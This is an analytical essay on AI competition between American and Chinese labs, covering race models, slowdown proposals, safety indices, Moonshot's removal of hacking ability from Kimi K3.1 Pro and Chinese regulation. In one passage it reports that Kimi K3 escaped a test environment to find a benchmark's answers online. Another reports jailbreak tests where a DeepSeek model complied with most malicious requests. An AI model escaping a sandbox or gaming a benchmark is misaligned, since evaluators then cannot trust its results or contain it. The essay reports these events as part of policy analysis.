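Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same chance of being the most capable, but Chinese labs have far fewer good chips. An American leader's closest rival is therefore usually American. Amodei puts American labs a few months apart and Chinese models further back. When capabilities are known, as they roughly are for labs that publish test scores, only the nearest rival puts pressure on the leader. So ten Chinese labs well behind the leader add no more pressure than one, unless competition helps one of them catch up.

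Differences in enmity could change that. The model gives all teams the same enmity, though the paper that introduced it suggests letting enmity vary. By the formula *Δ*/*e*, a Chinese lab twice as far behind as the nearest American rival would limit the leader's precautions just as much if its enmity were twice as high.

The model also assumes a race with a single finish line. Real labs release a new AI system every few months, and a lab that falls behind can try again. Labs therefore gain less from cutting corners on any one release, but they are tempted to do so much more often. The assumption would fit better if AI systems began to improve themselves without people, because a short lead might then become permanent.

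The model also leaves out copying, which makes rivals more alike in capability and so has much the same effect as lowering *μ*. With five teams, full enmity and no information, lowering *μ* from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%.

In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but an actual lab in tenth place can also release something dangerous. If it releases open weights, it can't take them back. In this respect, the model understates the danger of having many labs.

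Precautions don't always put a lab at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices attract researchers, so other companies copy those practices to compete for staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its example encourages other companies to race as well as to adopt its safety practices.

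### Can the United States slow down if China doesn't?

Opponents of slowing AI development often cite fear of China. When Amodei proposed a slower pace in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). The American and Chinese governments did not. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against the plan.

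Trump's position in November was less absolute. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they don't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. How much regulation he would accept therefore depends partly on how far ahead he thinks the United States is.

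Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But his company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all American labs to wait 60 to 90 days.

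These steps would use up only part of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months in developing AI that can do nearly all office work. If China didn't slow down at all, the lead would shrink to between 1 and 8.5 months. If Zhang Yaqin is right that the lead is only two or three months, China would develop this AI first.

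If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would probably slow down a little too, because they learn from American models. If half their progress came from copying, a four-month American delay would shrink the American lead by about two months. But an American slowdown alone wouldn't end the pressure on Chinese labs, because they would still have to keep up with each other.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that slowing down for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead Amodei describes, so the United States would need either China's cooperation or some way to hold China back. He wants to pursue both by seeking a safety agreement while keeping export controls. Lifland thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious,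 and resume slowly if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but says the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. These are fair objections to treating every month of the lead as vital. They are weaker if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

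It is unclear whether Beijing would agree to limits. President Xi spoke of AI and the "wellbeing of humanity" at a 2025 summit of Pacific economies. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he used the phrase "overstretching the national security concept", which Chinese officials commonly use to criticize American trade restrictions. Both remarks appear in the reading list for Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Neither remark commits China to slowing down or rules out an agreement. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on than a limit on training.

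Some Chinese labs might welcome a limit that applied to all their rivals. Z.ai and MiniMax lose money because they have to keep training new models, much as solar makers lost money because none of them could safely raise prices alone. Beijing also has more power over its labs than it needed to restrain polysilicon makers. An agreement might be easier to check than one would expect with so many labs, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place. Inspectors could focus on a few large sites such as Ulanqab, but they would also need to track the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

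## Does competition leave Chinese labs less to spend on safety?

Competition probably reduces what Chinese labs spend on safety, mainly because they lose customers if they delay, not because they are short of money. Safety spending includes staff, computing power and time as well as cash. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai, yet a panel of outside experts gave the two companies almost identical safety scores in 2026.

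### The argument and its weak points

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition thins the labs' profit margins.
2. Companies with thin margins cut spending that earns nothing.
3. Safety work earns nothing.
4. So labs in a crowded market cut safety work.

The first premise is mostly right. MiniMax, for example, kept only 17.9% of its revenue after running costs in the first half of 2026.

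The second premise fits carmakers better than labs. Labs spend heavily on research that may never earn anything, and investors pay for most of it. A safety team of 30 people who each cost 2 million yuan a year would add about $9 million, or 1.5%, to MiniMax's research spending. A lab that can raise money for its next model can afford such a team.

Chips and time are scarcer. Testing a model for dangerous abilities uses chips that could be training the next model or serving customers, and a lab that waits for the results may release its model after a rival's.

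Some safety work earns money, so the third premise is only partly true. Customers want a model that makes fewer mistakes, and Moonshot advertises that Kimi K3.1 Pro makes false claims less often than K3. A lab must also make its chatbot refuse certain questions before offering it to the Chinese public. But stopping someone from using a model to attack a power grid mostly protects people who aren't the lab's customers. Research on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, may earn nothing.

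If competition matters, it should therefore harm work on loss of control most. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported roughly this pattern for early 2026. Safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### What a month of testing costs

Suppose two labs each release a new model every two months, about as often as Z.ai does, and each earns 100 million yuan a month. Testing each model takes a month and costs 5 million yuan. If only one lab tests, its rival has the newer model every other month and earns 150 million of the labs' combined 200 million yuan in that month.

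| Who tests for a month | Careful lab's profit over two months | Rival's profit over two months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 million yuan | 200 million yuan |
| Only the careful lab | 145 million yuan | 250 million yuan |
| Both | 195 million yuan | 195 million yuan |

Testing costs a lab 55 million yuan if its rival doesn't test and 5 million if its rival does. The labs in this example are very profitable, so the pressure to skip tests doesn't depend on thin margins. A rule requiring both labs to test would remove most of the cost, though a foreign lab outside the rule could still take their customers.

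In practice the loss is smaller than in the example, because a lab can run some tests during training and customers don't all switch to the newest model at once.

### High-speed rail had no price war

The Ministry of Railways built China's high-speed lines, ran the trains and supervised their safety. It opened its first 350 km/h line in 2008 and had about 8,000 kilometres of high-speed track by the end of 2010. On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, and the signals failed to show that a train had stopped on the line. A second train ran into it, killing 40 people.

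Government investigators found serious design flaws in the equipment, which a state-owned company had developed, and blamed the ministry for approving it without proper checks. The ministry was trying to meet political targets for new track, with no separate regulator able to stop it, and nobody had cut costs to survive a price war.

The strongest measures came after the crash. The government suspended approval of new railway projects, ordered safety inspections and lowered speeds across the network. The railway ministry had slowed its fastest trains to 300 km/h a few weeks before the crash, after its minister lost his post in a corruption case. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and gave train operations and safety supervision to separate bodies. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 km/h in 2017.

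These rules were easy to apply because one organisation controlled the trains, so no rival could win passengers by running faster while others slowed down.

### Electric cars had many rivals and late rules

Carmakers compete on features as well as price, so they resemble AI labs more closely. In February 2025 BYD began including driver assistance in most of its models at no extra cost, even one that sold for 69,800 yuan, and several rivals followed.

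On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui, killing three students. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on, and that the system had warned the driver only seconds before the crash. The car was the standard version, without the laser sensor fitted to more expensive versions. It is unclear whether that sensor would have prevented the crash.

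In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do or present it as autonomous driving, and it tightened its control over software updates. A draft compulsory safety standard for driver-assistance systems followed in September, after companies had been selling and advertising them for years.

The government acted earlier on batteries, though only after years of fires. An older standard required a battery to give passengers at least five minutes' warning before a fire reached them. The current one, issued in spring 2025, requires a battery not to catch fire or explode for at least two hours after one of its cells overheats. It has applied to new models since July 2026.

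None of these rules ended the price war. A month after the ministry's warning about advertising, BYD cut the prices of 22 models. But a carmaker can't legally undercut its rivals with a new model whose battery fails the test, so it has to save money elsewhere. Regulators can therefore protect safety without restoring profits if they have a good test. They can test a battery by overheating one cell and waiting two hours, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether an AI model would deceive its developers.

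### What Chinese labs do about safety

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Testing for risks | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
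|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

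None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, a document that explains which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three failed on risk testing, which includes checking whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They did better on current harms, which covers privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and standard safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta in that category.

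The reviewers found that Z.ai has built some safety research into its products, and that Alibaba has safety staff in its Qwen team and a security team for the wider group. But the institute attributes the Chinese ratings largely to government rules, not to the companies' own initiative. One comment calls leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), praised Chinese companies for content labelling and incident reporting, which Chinese rules require.

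The index partly measures openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and another is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A lab that did careful work in private would score badly. The index also leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent.

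Direct tests of models avoid some of these problems. Concordia AI monitored models from 15 developers around the world in the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that only 40% of models scored above 80 on safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT were the only families that stayed above 80 in every test. On a separate test of honesty, 30% of models scored below 50.

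American government testers found a larger gap in September 2025. When they used a common method of getting around safeguards, an older DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek has released several models since, so the figure may no longer apply.

A joint British and American assessment in July 2026 found that Kimi K3 was less capable than the best models it was compared with and had weak safeguards. According to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 failed to get its own code to run on the target in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The most capable comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The agencies tested the American models with their outer safeguards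 switched off, so the assessment doesn't compare what an ordinary user could do with each model.

Voluntary promises have had little effect. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept that promise and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a set of Chinese commitments.

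The best Chinese example of safety work comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. Working with Concordia AI, the lab published a framework that defines "red lines" at which a developer should stop. It also tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological risks and deception, and found that none had crossed a red line.

No Chinese lab seems to publish its safety budget or the size of its safety team, so it is impossible to check directly whether a lab spends less on safety when its profit margin falls.

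### Do richer labs take more care?

Money alone doesn't explain the grades. Alibaba and Z.ai have very different resources, but their scores differ by only 0.01. DeepSeek had a hedge fund's backing and scored lower than both. The American company xAI also scored lower than Z.ai, despite having far more money.

The three highest scores belong to rich American labs, and wealth may have helped. But those labs have also retreated from safety promises under pressure from rivals. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These companies could more easily afford to pause for a few months than MiniMax could, so their retreat supports the argument about delay better than the argument about margins.

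OpenAI's example is another reason to doubt that money is enough. In 2023 the company promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but dissolved the team within a year.

Regulation may explain more of the difference between the countries. Five American companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and Chinese companies do best where Chinese rules apply. Public criticism can also help. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to counter competitive pressure that may reward profits over safety.

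### Why Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot AI gave up some of a new model's abilities for safety, which we would not expect from the simple argument. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The company promised to release the full weights by 4 November.

According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot reported that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to attack systems. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

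Moonshot then measured the effect using real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control by running its own code.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

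The four comparison figures come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. They are Moonshot's own, from a private test that outsiders can't repeat.

The released version is still much better at hacking than K3, but the removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. That drop fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limit of cyber ability with open weights, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also reports. According to Maier, Moonshot says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

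A standard based on other models loosens whenever any lab releases a more capable model. If DeepSeek published a model that solved 95% of the tasks, Moonshot could release one that solved 94% and still keep to its principle. Competition could therefore raise the accepted level of danger without anyone breaking a promise.

The precaution seems to have done little harm to Moonshot's business. The company didn't have to delay the release by months or give up a large market. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, so most customers probably wouldn't notice the change. Security companies are the main exception, and Moonshot itself argues that open models can help organisations check old software for flaws.

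Moonshot also had reasons to look careful. K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online, the White House had accused the company of using banned chips, and it had reportedly filed to sell shares in Hong Kong. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that China had also proposed export controls a week earlier that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have started training before the proposal appeared, but it may have expected similar controls.

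Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model on security data. Removing knowledge from a model is harder to undo than training it to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing material, but plenty of that material is public.

### What the state requires

China's binding rules mostly concern the content that models produce for the public. Labs must pass a security assessment before registering a chatbot. Under the assessment's technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with political content and including discrimination and privacy violations. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

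These rules give labs a reason to build filters and test their models' answers. They have much less effect on models that labs use only internally or that foreigners download, because registration applies to services offered to the public in China.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the new article commits the government to supporting AI research and improving its monitoring of risks, but creates no new duties for developers.

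The national AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risks more directly. Its second version, from September 2025, addresses loss of control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, so a lab faces no penalty simply for ignoring it. CAICT also invited companies to register for safety assessments in 2026, with certificates and published results, according to *ChinAI #351*.

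Officials seem more worried about misuse than about loss of control. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over very advanced AI medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely to arise soon. The same think tank found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A lab that follows the government's priorities would therefore have little reason to study loss of control.

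The state can react quickly once it notices a problem. When an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular, the national cybersecurity response centre issued warnings, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on its risks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the main standards body then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely. As with cars, the guidance came after people had started using the product. Waiting that long is riskier with a dangerous open model because, unlike an agent that users can uninstall, it can't be recalled.

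Another obstacle is that the officials who could stop a release often can't judge whether it is dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the bodies that know how to test models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. The American testing process set up in June 2026 is also voluntary.

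### Would fewer, state-owned labs be safer?

A state-led merger of leading labs looks unlikely by 2028, but some people might welcome one on safety grounds. Three labs would be easier to inspect than ten. Each could put more computing power into safety tests, and regulators could more easily make all three wait for the results. A state owner could also accept losses that private investors would not. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams usually makes disaster less likely.

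State ownership might also tie the labs more closely to national aims, including military ones. If officials saw AI mainly as a contest with the United States, a state-owned lab could have more reason to hurry than MiniMax, which wants to sell abroad. In the version of the race model where nobody knows how capable any lab is, halving the number of labs doesn't improve safety if their enmity doubles.

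Outsiders would probably also learn less. Open weights let independent researchers test a model, and labs that compete for customers and foreign investors have some reason to publish results. After the Wenzhou train crash, railway workers buried part of the wreckage within a day, and censors soon restricted news coverage. A state that owned its AI labs would have similar reasons to hide an accident.

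The railways also suggest that the number of companies matters less than who can stop them. A single ministry could have acted carefully, but it was supervising itself. China has since imposed one battery standard on dozens of competing carmakers without merging them, and it could require the ten or so frontier AI labs to pass the same tests before releasing a model. The regulator would need people who understand the models, the power to delay a release, and enough independence to use that power against a lab the government wants to succeed.
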